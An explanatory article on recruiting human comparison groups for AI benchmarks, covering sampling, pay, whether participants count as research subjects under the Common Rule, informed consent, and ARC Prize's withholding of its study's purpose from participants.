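# Ethical and practical limits on recruiting human comparison groups for AI evaluations

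## What a human baseline is and how people are recruited for one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring answers, that researchers use to measure what AI models can do. A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people, called the comparison group, on the same tasks. Claims that a model is below, at or above "human level" depend on these groups, which range from two people to more than a thousand. Researchers have to find these people, explain the study to them, keep them at a screen for an hour or for five, and pay them. Ethical and practical limits apply at each step and affect the score. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found none in 305 of the 451 papers it reviewed.

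### What the comparison is for

The most modest use of a human baseline is to show that people can do the tasks at all. If nobody can answer a question, a model's failure on it may only mean that the answer key is wrong. A score collected for this purpose doesn't have to come from typical people, so it misleads readers who later take it for the human level. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected new human scores on ten benchmarks of questions about images. On one benchmark, which tests small details in large pictures, the published human score was 98.95%. Their own participants, who answered a sample of 96 questions and could not zoom in, scored 60.6% at best, where guessing would give 50%. Kang and colleagues do not fault the earlier researchers, who had only wanted to show that the task was solvable.

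A baseline also helps readers interpret a score. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives the example of a 10% score, which could be strong or poor without a comparison. It also asks that baselines be statistically robust. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) rescales benchmarks so that the human baseline is 100% and a model at 105% is 5% better than the baseline. This makes the chart easy to read, though the people behind the 100% differ from one benchmark to the next. Sometimes nobody was tested. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets two of its human bars, for office tasks and household tasks, at 100% because people routinely do these tasks, which is probably a fair assumption.

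Stanford HAI lists several long-running benchmarks on which the best models now meet or exceed the human score, and others on which they do not. For example, the top model read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. Such comparisons matter most in the reports AI companies publish on dangerous capabilities, because the companies cite those results when they judge how risky a model is. In the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that a company may describe a model as above the human average without defining how expert the humans were. They ask developers to describe the people, how they were recruited and how their performance was elicited, or to explain why a human baseline was not appropriate or feasible.

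### Three questions that need different people

"How do humans do on this?" can mean at least three things: whether anyone can do the task, how well a typical adult does it, or how well a trained professional does it. Each question calls for a different comparison group and a different reference human, meaning the person or statistic (the mean, the median, the second best, or the best) used to represent human performance.

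To find out whether anyone can do a task, researchers need a few willing people and a pass mark. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that were easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. They gave each of 315 candidate questions to four people and discarded any that fewer than three solved. They then audited the rest for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, which left 136. Human accuracy was 80.3% on the full set and 90.8% on the remaining questions. The second figure reflects the filtering as much as people's ability, because questions that people often got wrong had been removed.

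On the ARC-AGI benchmarks, abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, the human baseline depends heavily on whether it measures the average person or what anyone in a group can solve. The leaderboard for the second edition lists human performance as 100% because at least two people, out of nine or ten who tried, solved each task. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that the average participant solved at most 53% of the tasks on which the leaderboard ranks models. The third edition consists of small games without instructions, and the foundation again required that at least two people beat each one. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. Players finished the whole game in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. The games therefore count as 100% solvable by humans even though a member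 of the public usually fails to finish one. For the first edition, *H-ARC* (2024) reported the average score separately from the share of tasks that anybody solved, which seems the better practice.

Typical adults are harder to find. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the model. They would then place the model on the human distribution by the percentage of people it outperforms. Practice is some way behind this proposal. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or people from online platforms. They also use a broader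 reference population than Burnell and colleagues do, comparing models with the whole world population, including everyone who never finished school.

Baselines from trained professionals involve fewer people and more effort per person. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing machine-learning experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the outcomes of experiments, matched each expert's field to the questions, and 74.4% of its experts held doctorates. With so few people per task, the result can depend on which person the AI is compared with. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted each task, which involved building a working AI agent. The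 AI system trailed the stronger of the two on most tasks, but neither the AI system nor the humans were consistently ahead across the whole benchmark.

### From 500 questions to a human score

Suppose a team has written a benchmark of 500 short questions about everyday paperwork, such as bus timetables, gas bills and the leaflets in boxes of pills. This example follows the usual steps for setting up a human baseline.

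The team wants to know how a typical adult does, so it chooses a population of adults of all ages and levels of schooling in one country. A team with a different question might want several groups. *AwarenessBench* (2026) included 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. Selection bias limits this step, because people who volunteer for studies differ from people who do not.

Researchers then need a way to reach these people, and online platforms are the quickest. Sites such as Prolific keep large pools of crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks and studies over the internet, and let researchers filter them by language, country or device. *ScrapeBench* (2026) recruited 180 people this way and paid each a flat $9 for 20 to 40 minutes. But researchers can't see who is doing the task or whether a chatbot is helping.

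An in-person panel fixes that, but it costs money and limits who can take part. ARC Prize brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and paid them about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they beat. It reports 458 participants in its released study, while the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports 486 across all the candidate games. The sessions ran on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, so only people who could get to the centre on a weekday could take part.

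Researchers mostly recruit experts through professional networks, such as former colleagues, university departments, and firms that keep lists of specialists. Experts are few, their time is expensive, and their employers may object to their taking part. Researchers recruit children through schools and families. They usually need both a parent's permission and the child's agreement, and often need a school's cooperation first, so any of several people can refuse.

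The remaining option is to recruit the researchers' own colleagues, who are nearby and unpaid. But colleagues may know what the benchmark is meant to show, and junior ones may find it awkward to refuse. Kelly and colleagues guarded against some of this by barring anyone who had written or reviewed a question from answering it, and the *AppSci-Bench* researchers excluded the people who had written the tasks. Some baselines have also relied on very small groups of unclear origin. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), only two people took the initial human test of the original ARC private tasks, scoring 97% and 98%.

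The team with the 500 questions picks an online platform. Before it can start, it submits its plan for ethics review, an independent check on how the study will treat participants. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) does this. Kang and colleagues, for example, worked under an IRB-approved protocol. Review takes time, and it is not always clear whether people who answer benchmark questions count as research subjects.

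The team then informs and screens participants. The *AwarenessBench* researchers obtained written consent and handed out a sheet with the expected duration (up to five hours), advice on breaks and a ban on AI tools. Deciding how much to reveal about a study's purpose is difficult, because knowing it may change how people behave. ARC Prize never mentioned AI testing to its participants. In *M3-BENCH* (2026), a study of social behaviour in games, participants learned at the end that their data would serve as a human baseline for AI. People can also be screened out for practical reasons. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the researchers turned away participants from Italy and Germany because some of the links in the tasks did not work there. Each such filter makes the group slightly less representative of the population the team intended to recruit from.

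Participant burden, the time and fatigue involved in taking part in a study, limits how many questions each person can answer. The typical question in *Humanity's First Exam* took people about a minute and a half. At that pace, all 500 questions would take twelve and a half hours, and few people would sit through that or stay sharp if they did. The team therefore recruits 100 people and gives each of them 50 questions, about 75 minutes' work. This yields ten answers per question, but no one person takes the whole benchmark. If a test is short enough, each person can take all of it. In the *M3-BENCH* design, all 50 people complete all 24 tasks.

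The team pays £15 an hour, the rate in the complementarity study, or £18.75 per person and £1,875 in all. If the platform adds a fee of one third, as it did for *ScrapeBench*, the total is £2,500. Low pay is unfair and encourages people to rush, but very high pay can become undue influence, an offer that leads people to accept conditions they would otherwise refuse.

Some participants answer carelessly, so researchers usually include an attention check, a question with an obvious answer that catches people who are not reading. In the complementarity study, four of 424 participants failed the check and the researchers excluded them. ARC Prize discarded sessions in which players rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones, which it attributed to players misunderstanding the $5 bonus. Suppose the invented team excludes four people too. A rule against carelessness may also remove people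 who were only tired or slow, which would raise the human score.

Finally, the team computes the score. The 96 remaining participants gave 4,800 answers and got 3,840 right, a mean of 80%. The best participant got 47 of her 50 right, or 94%, though some of that will be luck. Of the 500 questions, 490 (98%) were each solved by at least two people. A model that scores 88% has beaten the average participant, lost to the best one, and missed questions that people solved. The headline result depends on which human the team chooses as its reference, and teams do change that choice. ARC Prize, which scores players by how few actions they need, first used the second-best player on each level and later switched to the median. Even this median covers only people who completed the level.

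### Why the model is easier to test

The team now runs the model. It answers all 500 questions, and then answers them all again five more times so that the team can see how much the score wobbles. Nobody asks for its consent or worries about its lunch break. A person can meet a puzzle for the first time only once, whereas each run of the model starts without any memory of the last. (The questions can leak into a model's training data, which spoils them in another way, and for this reason many teams keep part of a benchmark private.)

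A human baseline can contain far fewer answers than the model results it is compared with. Kelly and colleagues had each of 18 models answer 544 questions six times, for a total of 58,752 answers. Their human baseline has 1,260 answers, four for each candidate question, and nobody tested people on the reworded versions that make up three-quarters of the final benchmark. The study therefore measures how consistent models are across repeats and rewordings, but not how consistent people are. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, calls its comparison indicative because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

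Money limits how much a team can test a model. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the median human on a level, because full runs of the strongest models cost tens of thousands of dollars. But a team can plan around this limit. If the paperwork team finds that 40 of its questions were badly worded, it can fix them and rerun the model the same day. To redo the human score, it has to go back to the platform, pay again, and find people who have not already seen the questions.

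## When the people tested count as research subjects

Before the paperwork team tests anyone, it has to find out whether the people answering its questions are research subjects. If they are, an ethics board may have to approve the study first. Otherwise, they are closer to temporary staff, and contracts, platform rules and labour law protect them. In the United States, the answer depends on two definitions written with medical and behavioural experiments in mind, rather than tests of how well people read documents such as gas bills.

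### The Belmont principles

In 1932 the US Public Health Service recruited several hundred Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, for a study of syphilis. Officials did not tell the infected men their diagnosis and left them untreated until 1972, long after penicillin was available (McKee, 2023, *Human Participants in AI Research*). Congress responded by creating a national commission, which published its ethical principles in 1979 as *The Belmont Report*, now on the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) website.

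The commission named three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make an informed decision about whether to take part, and protecting those who are less able to decide. Beneficence means not harming participants, and maximizing a study's possible benefits while minimizing its possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, and under this principle the commission warned against picking groups simply because they are easily available or easy to manipulate.

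That warning applies, to a lesser degree, to AI researchers, who often test whoever is easy to reach. Spending an hour on bus timetables is far less harmful than being left with untreated syphilis, but the crowdworkers who do it may not be the people who benefit from a better benchmark.

### Two definitions and four people

The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, turns these principles into requirements. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them through an intervention or interaction and then uses, studies or analyses it. Interaction includes communication alone, so filling in an online form counts. A person is also a human subject if the researcher obtains or uses private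 information that identifies them, even without contact. Neither definition depends on whether the person is paid.

A public benchmark with a human baseline will usually be research in this sense, since its makers want the result to hold beyond the people they tested. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether the information they collect is "about" those people.

Suppose the paperwork team hires a crowdworker to help write the answer key. She reads a timetable and types that the last bus leaves at 22:40. The team has interacted with her and will use what she typed, but the information is about the bus, not her. If she is wrong, the team just corrects the key.

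A week later the same woman takes the test as a member of the comparison group, on questions she has not seen. She reads another timetable and types 21:15. This time the team marks her answer, records how long she took, and averages her score with other people's to estimate how well adults cope with paperwork. If she makes a mistake, it counts towards the result. The team is now collecting information about her and analysing it to learn about a wider population. Kaushik, Lipton and London, in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2023), treat this kind of study as the clear case, where crowdworkers are human subjects just as they would be in medicine or social science.

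Suppose a company contracts a debt adviser to answer the harder questions. Her score is information about her too, even if the company calls her a contractor. Kaushik and colleagues note that an agreement can change what people are entitled to without changing whether the activity is work or research. If she only wrote questions or graded the model's answers, she would be in the same position as the crowdworker writing the answer key. In practice, the definition of a human subject may never be applied, because the Common Rule does not cover many private companies.

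An employee of the AI laboratory who takes the test fits the definition of a research subject just as the adviser does, but he is less free to refuse. McKee warns of coercion when researchers recruit from their own company's staff. The employee's score may also reach his manager, to whom a poor result would matter more than it would to a stranger on a crowdwork platform.

### The dispute over crowdworkers

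Researchers disagree about whether crowdworkers who write the answer key for an evaluation count as human subjects. According to Kaushik and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Shmueli and colleagues, *Beyond Fair Pay*, suggests that all crowdworkers in machine learning do. Shmueli and colleagues pointed out that crowdworkers fill many roles, which makes it hard to separate information about them from information that merely comes from them. They may have held the view less firmly than this summary implies, since McKee quotes them calling the question "a gray area that is open to interpretation". McKee leans towards including crowdworkers because the resulting oversight could spare them unnecessary harm. Some crowdworkers spend their days labelling disturbing or abusive material.

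Kaushik and colleagues reply that researchers sometimes label datasets themselves, and nobody thinks this makes them subjects of their own study. Hiring a crowdworker does not change the task, so they argue that the crowdworker should also count as a member of the research team. They add that if supplying information were enough to make someone a human subject, every member of every research team would be one, in medicine as well as in AI. They accept that labellers can be harmed, but would protect them through labour and workplace rules.

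The symmetry argument seems right about labelling, but for a human baseline it implies that the people tested are research subjects. A researcher who takes her own test and includes her score in the average is one of the people measured, and Kaushik and colleagues group self-experimentation with ordinary human-subjects research. Both sides of the dispute would therefore count the members of a comparison group as subjects. For human baselines, the dispute matters mostly to the people who write and check the questions.

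Ethics boards also disagree. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College that interviews about things, products or policies, such as the cafeteria menu, might not count as human-subjects research. Under Loyola University's guidance, the answer depends on whether the researchers will publish the data and whether they interact with people through interviews, assessments, surveys or observation. Loyola could therefore treat a labelling project as human-subjects research even if Whittier did not.

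A person can also become a research subject after the work is over. Suppose a team has five workers answer each question to build an answer key, then later reports how often a single worker agreed with the final key as "human accuracy". The same answers are now data about the workers. Kaushik and colleagues advise researchers to return to the review board when their research questions change in this way.

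Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole in which one team collects answers, removes the names and releases the data, and another team then analyses the workers, with neither study clearly needing review. Something close to this happened in 2019, when Geva and colleagues took published datasets with anonymous worker codes and trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. Kaushik and colleagues would close the loophole by adding the word "releases" to the definition of a human subject, so that anyone collecting such data for release would need approval first.

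### Exempt research

Testing human subjects does not always require a full review. HHS exempts several kinds of research, two of which suit human baselines well. The first is studies that involve only educational tests (cognitive, diagnostic, aptitude or achievement), surveys, interviews or observation of public behaviour. The second is "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. These must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to offend or embarrass the participants. HHS's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles, and the ARC-AGI benchmarks involve much the same kinds of task.

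Both exemptions depend on privacy. A study qualifies if the researchers record answers in a way that does not readily identify anyone, or if disclosure could not reasonably expose participants to legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. Otherwise a board has to do a limited review of the privacy arrangements. Disclosure is unlikely to harm a crowdworker who misreads a gas bill, but it could harm a surgeon whose name appears beside a poor score on a surgery benchmark. In a group of two dozen specialists, colleagues may guess who is who even without names. Children have extra protection, and the exemption for puzzles and games does not cover them.

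That exemption also does not apply if researchers deceive participants about the study's nature or purpose, unless the participants agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled. It is debatable whether ARC Prize's silence about AI testing would count as deception, and the exemption for educational tests has no such condition. Still, a university team that copied the design would be wise to raise the question with its review board.

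It is less clear who decides that a study is exempt. Kaushik and colleagues write that only a board can, and that a researcher who starts without asking breaks the rules even if the study would have qualified. But the paragraph they cite requires board review of exempt research only when a limited review is a condition of the exemption. A university may have a stricter policy, so asking first is the safe course.

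When a board conducts a full review, it considers whether the risks are as small as sound design allows and reasonable for the knowledge the study is expected to produce, whether the selection of participants is fair, and whether the arrangements for consent and privacy are adequate. HHS tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge as risks, so a board is not supposed to weigh the fear a translator may have that her score will help a company replace translators. McKee asks when it is ethical to recruit people to train models that will replace them. The Common Rule leaves that question largely to the researchers and the people they recruit.

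At a workshop held by the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech observed that many AI projects do not readily fit the definition of human-subjects research, and that many of those that do may be exempt and receive limited oversight. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) summarizes the workshop.

### Companies, governments and teams without a board

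The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. McKee reports that virtually all American academic institutions apply it to their research, whoever funds the work. A private company that pays for its own human baseline, has no university partner and has not agreed to follow the rule is generally outside it, though state law may still apply. This gap is large because technology companies do much of the research in AI.

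Some companies also argue that they are only improving a product, not producing generalizable knowledge. That may be fair for a quick check of a new interface, but it is a weak defence when the company claims that a model outperforms doctors, which is a general claim about the model and about doctors. Keeping the results private does not settle whether a study is research. One example Jenkins gave at the OHRP workshop, a study of whether people eat more in front of the television, was research whether or not anyone published it.

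Several companies have set up their own review bodies. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, lists one at Microsoft Research from 2013 and one at Google DeepMind from 2019. He argues that reviewers should have no part in the research and no financial interest in its outcome. Employees who hold company shares may not meet the second condition. The Common Rule requires a review board to have at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. It also bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest.

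Teams without their own review board need other ways to protect participants. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested 600 people from Prolific on sorting images and text into categories, some with suggestions from an AI model and some without. The unaided group was in effect a human baseline. The researchers worked for companies and their institution had no review board, so they followed a conference's ethics guidelines, checked that the material was suitable, tried the tests on themselves, told participants what data they would collect, obtained consent, paid what they considered a fair wage, and looked at who had taken part. These steps were sensible, but the researchers were judging their own study. Such teams could also use an outside board, an arrangement the Common Rule already provides for.

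McKee, drawing on the ethicist Søren Holm, notes that the Belmont principles influenced European research ethics only indirectly, and that behavioural researchers in Europe largely managed to resist formal regulation. In Britain, research ethics committees review studies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart apply to companies as well as universities, so a firm outside the Common Rule still has duties towards European participants. But those duties concern personal data, and they do not require anyone to consider whether a test is worth the participants' time.

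For *REALITYTEST*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and then put the replies to AI models. Staff at the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ran the study. A single internal committee of the department examined both the research ethics and the data protection, including whether the study needed a formal data-protection impact assessment, and approved it. Some participants recorded their voices, which can identify a speaker, so the researchers restricted the recordings to vetted applicants.

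The study had approval, but its open dataset contains individual written answers, though without names or demographic details. The consent form had told participants that any public data would be aggregated.

### What papers and checklists report

McKee tried to measure how often AI researchers reported these protections in the early 2020s. He split 9,556 papers from two large conferences, AAAI (2021 to 2023) and NeurIPS (2021 and 2022), into sections of 1,000 characters. He used a language model to classify whether each section described collecting new data from people, and then to combine its notes into a verdict on the whole paper. For papers classified as collecting such data, he also used the model to find any mention of ethics review, consent and payment. Spot checks removed a few false positives, leaving 838 papers (8.8%) that collected new data from people.

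| What the paper reported | AAAI | NeurIPS | Both, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | 9.9% | 53.6% | 25.8% |
| Consent | 2.6% | 43.8% | 17.5% |
| Compensation | 19.5% | 33.6% | 24.6% |

The average describes neither conference well. It is closer to the AAAI figures because AAAI supplied roughly 530 of the 838 papers, an estimate based on the percentages. These numbers are still better than those in an earlier count by Shmueli and colleagues, which Kaushik and colleagues cite. That count found that only 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers at leading language-processing venues from 2015 to 2020 mentioned ethics review or an exemption.

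McKee's figures measure what papers report, so they are not a rate of misconduct. His instructions to the language model counted annotators and labellers as participants, so some of the 838 papers probably involved only people like the woman writing the answer key, whom many boards would not regard as subjects. A study may also have had a review that its paper does not mention. At NeurIPS, more papers reported ethics review than consent, although a board would normally ask about consent, which suggests that some authors obtained consent but did not report it. McKee calls the analysis exploratory and recommends pairing the automated reading with expert review.

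Conferences have tried to improve matters with guidelines and checklists. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) found that leading AI venues had begun to set protocols for collecting human data, but that authors followed them inconsistently. Psychology papers that used crowdworkers disclosed ethics reviews and payment far more often than AI papers did. Some of the gap between NeurIPS and AAAI may come from what each conference asked authors to disclose.

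The wording of the questions matters. McKee would have authors state whether a review took place before data collection, which body did it, what it decided, the protocol number, and whether participants knew of the connection to AI research. Readers could check those answers, unlike a ticked box. If asked only whether a board approved their study, Cresswell and colleagues would have to answer no, despite their long and candid account of what they did. Gausen and colleagues could answer yes without revealing the mismatch between their consent form and their dataset.

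Checklists can also lead researchers to put people in the wrong category. McKee describes the Association for Computational Linguistics checklist as distinguishing "human annotators (e.g., crowdworkers)" from human subjects. This distinction makes sense for labelling, but a team that recruited its comparison group on Prolific might list those people as annotators out of habit, even though they are the clearest human subjects in the paper.

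## What participants are told and what they can agree to

Once the paperwork team accepts that its participants are research subjects, it has to explain what they would be agreeing to. The Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) requires researchers to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding, in language they can understand, with the key points first. Researchers must also give them time to think and ask questions, and keep pressure to a minimum. Many human baselines are exempt from these requirements or outside the Common Rule, but the list of things to explain is useful to any team.

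### The elements of informed consent

This table applies the main elements to the paperwork study. It leaves out those that matter mostly in medicine, such as alternative treatments.

| What researchers must explain | What the paperwork team would write |
|---|---|
| That this is research, its purpose, its length and the procedure | "We will compare your answers with those of AI systems." There are 50 questions, which take about 75 minutes |
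| Foreseeable risks and discomforts | Tiredness, and possible embarrassment if anyone could trace a poor score |
| Benefits to the participant or to others | Little for the participant; a better test of AI systems for everyone else |
| How far records will stay confidential | Who sees individual answers, and whether the team will publish them or only averages |
| Whom to contact | A researcher for questions, and ideally someone outside the team for complaints |
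| That people may refuse or stop without penalty | How to stop, and what the team pays for an unfinished session |
| Possible later uses of identifiable data | Whether the team may remove names and pass the answers to other researchers without asking again |
| The consequences of withdrawing, where appropriate | The last date on which the team can find and delete someone's answers |

The list of consent disclosures does not mention who funds the research or whether the answers might train an AI model. It covers commercial profit only for biological specimens, so it does not require telling participants that a company could profit from their answers. The reasonable-person standard probably does require these disclosures, because a person who would happily help a university check a chatbot may feel differently about helping an AI company. One sentence is enough to tell participants which they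 would be helping.

The consent form should ask separately whether participants' answers may be used to train models, since someone may agree to be compared with a model but not want to help improve it. A team that plans to publish the answers cannot promise that nobody will train on them, and should tell participants so.

*REALITYTEST*, a British government study of how people check whether they are talking to an AI, includes its full consent form. The form named the lead researcher and her department, described the tasks and the pay, and explained that people could leave by closing the browser and still receive part of the money. It did not mention that the researchers would give participants' answers to AI models, or that others could use the answers to develop AI, which the dataset's terms allow. It also listed the lead researcher as the contact for both concerns and formal complaints,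 so participants would have had to send her even complaints about her own conduct.

*REALITYTEST* recruited participants through Prolific, then asked them separately for written consent. They had already accepted Prolific's terms when they joined the platform, but that was not consent to the study. People accept those terms before they know which studies they will be offered, so the terms cannot explain a particular study's purpose or risks.

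Mary Gray's 2024 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, describes an experiment in which researchers at Facebook and Cornell University altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread online. The users had signed up to Facebook but did not know about the experiment, which caused a public outcry when it came to light in 2014.

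### What ARC Prize withheld

In the large, recent human study for ARC-AGI-3, the organisers deliberately withheld its purpose from participants. ARC Prize held 90-minute sessions in San Francisco, which it calls focus groups. The 458 participants varied in age, education, income and line of work, and ARC Prize did not try to match any particular population. Its co-founder François Chollet wrote on Hacker News (as fchollet) that a large fraction were unemployed or under-employed.

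Participants had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize did not mention itself or AI testing to them "at any time". It later released replays of the 342 attempts at the public games, and anyone can study these replays move by move.

ARC Prize then used the results publicly in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which includes the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The launch event featured a conversation between Chollet and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

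The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, covers the sessions, payments and time limits in some detail but does not mention consent, ethics review or debriefing. These steps may still have happened, since AI papers often leave them out, and participants may well have signed something on arrival. But readers cannot tell what participants thought the study was for, or whether they knew that ARC Prize might publish their moves. Read literally, "at any time" would rule out an explanation at the end of the session, though ARC Prize could have written to people afterwards.

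### Whether equal information is a good reason

To keep the comparison fair, ARC Prize gave people and models the same basic prompt and told them which actions were available, but not that this was an ARC test. In its words, "Neither had an informational advantage." The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply.

This is a good reason to withhold hints about the games, but a weak one for withholding the purpose. Knowing that a machine will later play the same game does not help anyone work out what the coloured squares do. It does matter to people deciding whether to take part, a decision a model does not have to make. If ARC Prize wanted strict equality, it could also have told the models about the comparison by adding one line to the prompt.

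The people and the models also had less equal information than it sounds. The people were offered a cash bonus, which the models' prompt does not mention. A model may recognise a test even if its prompt does not name it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the previous edition, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which was not in the prompt. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data.

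The case for withholding the organisation's name is better. The benchmark measures how people cope with something new, and ARC Prize put preview games online before the launch. A participant who knew the name in advance could have found those games and practised. In a post on the previews, ARC Prize said it would not use website visitors' scores for the official baseline, because some visitors might have played anonymously before logging in. Even telling people at the end of a session is somewhat risky, because they might come back. In the human study for *ARC-AGI-2*, 407 people attended 515 sessions, so some came more than once. A recruiter can still tell people that the study compares humans with AI systems without naming the benchmark.

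Knowing about the comparison might still affect how people play. Some might try harder to beat the machine, while others might resent the comparison and stop trying. ARC Prize could have tested this by telling a random half of its participants and comparing the scores, but it reports no such test. The gain in validity from not telling participants is therefore a guess, but it is probably small because the bonus already gave everyone a reason to try.

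Failing to tell participants what a study is for harms those who would have refused to take part. McKee argues that researchers should tell people when they are contributing to AI development, because many may not want to support it. ARC Prize runs a competition with $2 million in prizes and says its goal is to close the gap between human and artificial intelligence. A participant who thinks that gap should stay open may have spent 90 minutes helping to set the target for AI systems. Consent exists partly to protect such people, even though most participants would probably not have minded.

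### Deception and debriefing

Ethics codes are clearer about lying about a study's purpose than about staying silent on it. The American Psychological Association's code, reproduced in Texas State University's *Research Ethics*, lists the purpose of the research first among the things psychologists must explain. The code's section on deception, which appears in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, permits deception only if the study's expected value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. Psychologists must then let people withdraw their data and explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when each person finishes and at the latest when data collection ends.

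Whether ARC Prize's silence counts as deception depends on what participants believed. If recruiters also used the term "focus group", some people may have assumed that a games company was testing a product. McKee's advice covers silence too. He thinks concealing the nature or goals of AI research conflicts with participants' autonomy. He also thinks researchers who deceive people need a convincing justification and should debrief them as soon as data collection ends.

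American rules give researchers two ways to withhold a study's purpose while telling participants that they are doing so. One is the exemption for puzzles and online games, which allows deception only if people agree to it beforehand. SACHRP, an HHS advisory committee, explained the exemption in *Attachment B* (2017): the risk is low, and asking for agreement in advance respects people's autonomy. The agreement therefore partly replaces the protection of a board's review, and it protects people less if they have little idea what they are agreeing to.

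The other way is to ask a review board to approve a consent form that omits the purpose. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the board must find that the risk is minimal, that the omission will not harm participants' rights or welfare, and that the study could not practicably be done without the omission. Researchers must also inform participants afterwards where appropriate. Researchers running a study like ARC Prize's would probably struggle to show that they need the omission, since people can play the same games after hearing about the comparison.

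As a compromise, researchers could give people a list of possible purposes, such as designing games, studying how people learn and evaluating AI systems, and ask them not to take part if they object to any of them. Participants would not know which purpose was the real one, but someone opposed to AI development could decline.

Debriefing undoes only part of the harm of deceiving participants. Athabasca University's *Principle H*, an older teaching text, describes the aims of debriefing as improving participants' understanding and removing harmful effects of the deception. Debriefing cannot give people back their time or the chance to refuse. The university's companion text, *Principle E*, cites a 1998 source reporting that complaints to ethics committees are infrequent, but that the most common kind comes from people upset at being deliberately misled. *Principle E* also advises researchers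 to remind participants that they can withdraw their data, which at least lets those who object stop contributing.

A participant who uses this right can leave a small human baseline short of data. Two of ARC Prize's public games, bp35 and sp80, each had only the required two winners, from 14 and 12 attempts respectively. If one of those winners had learned the study's purpose and withdrawn her data, ARC Prize would have had to test more people or drop the game. A team that plans to debrief participants should do so while it can still recruit replacements.

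### Agreeing to measure one's possible replacement

Few people solve abstract puzzles for a living, so the ARC-AGI-3 participants were not being tested on their own work. But suppose a company invites a translator to translate 20 contracts to compare her work with its model's. Her score may be used to support a claim that the model outperforms professional translators, and her clients may read that claim.

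Even though a review board is not supposed to weigh this risk, the company can still tell her about it, and it is hard to imagine a reasonable translator who would not want to know. McKee's question about people who train their own replacements applies less strongly here, since a score by itself does not teach a model to translate. But her 20 translations might, if the company keeps them as training examples. She would need to know about both uses before she could agree to either. (If she brings real contracts from work, her employer may have to agree as well.)

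Her consent has limited force. If she refuses, she avoids helping, but the company can ask another translator, and the profession is no safer. If she is short of work, she may agree for the fee, whatever the consent form contains. Gray argues that the Belmont principles deal with individual participants, while AI research often concerns whole groups, and suggests that researchers bring the interested parties together to decide what the risks and rewards are and how to share them. For a translation benchmark, the company could ask a translators' association to comment on the tasks, the choice of translators and the wording of any public claim, which would probably improve the benchmark too.

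The translator also has a selfish reason to accept. If good translators stay away, the company will test weaker ones and its model will look better than it is. Once she has agreed, she has reason to work more carefully than usual, which would raise the human score. That is a problem if the company wants to measure translators' normal work rather than their best.

### Secret questions and complaints

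Leaked questions can spoil a benchmark, so its makers have good reason to ask participants to keep them confidential. ARC Prize keeps 110 of its 135 games private. McKee notes that companies studying how people interact with advanced models may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements. He worries that participants may not report harm, even if the contract allows it, because they don't understand the exception or fear legal trouble or losing their pay. A crowdworker owed £18.75 is also unlikely to hire a lawyer to explain the contract.

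Keeping test questions secret can make it hard for participants to complain about them. A participant distressed by an image in the test, for example, can hardly explain why without describing it. The confidentiality agreement therefore needs to name people she can tell, such as the review board, the platform, a doctor or a lawyer. It should cover only the questions, so that she can still discuss her pay and how the researchers treated her, and it should not make her pay depend on staying silent.

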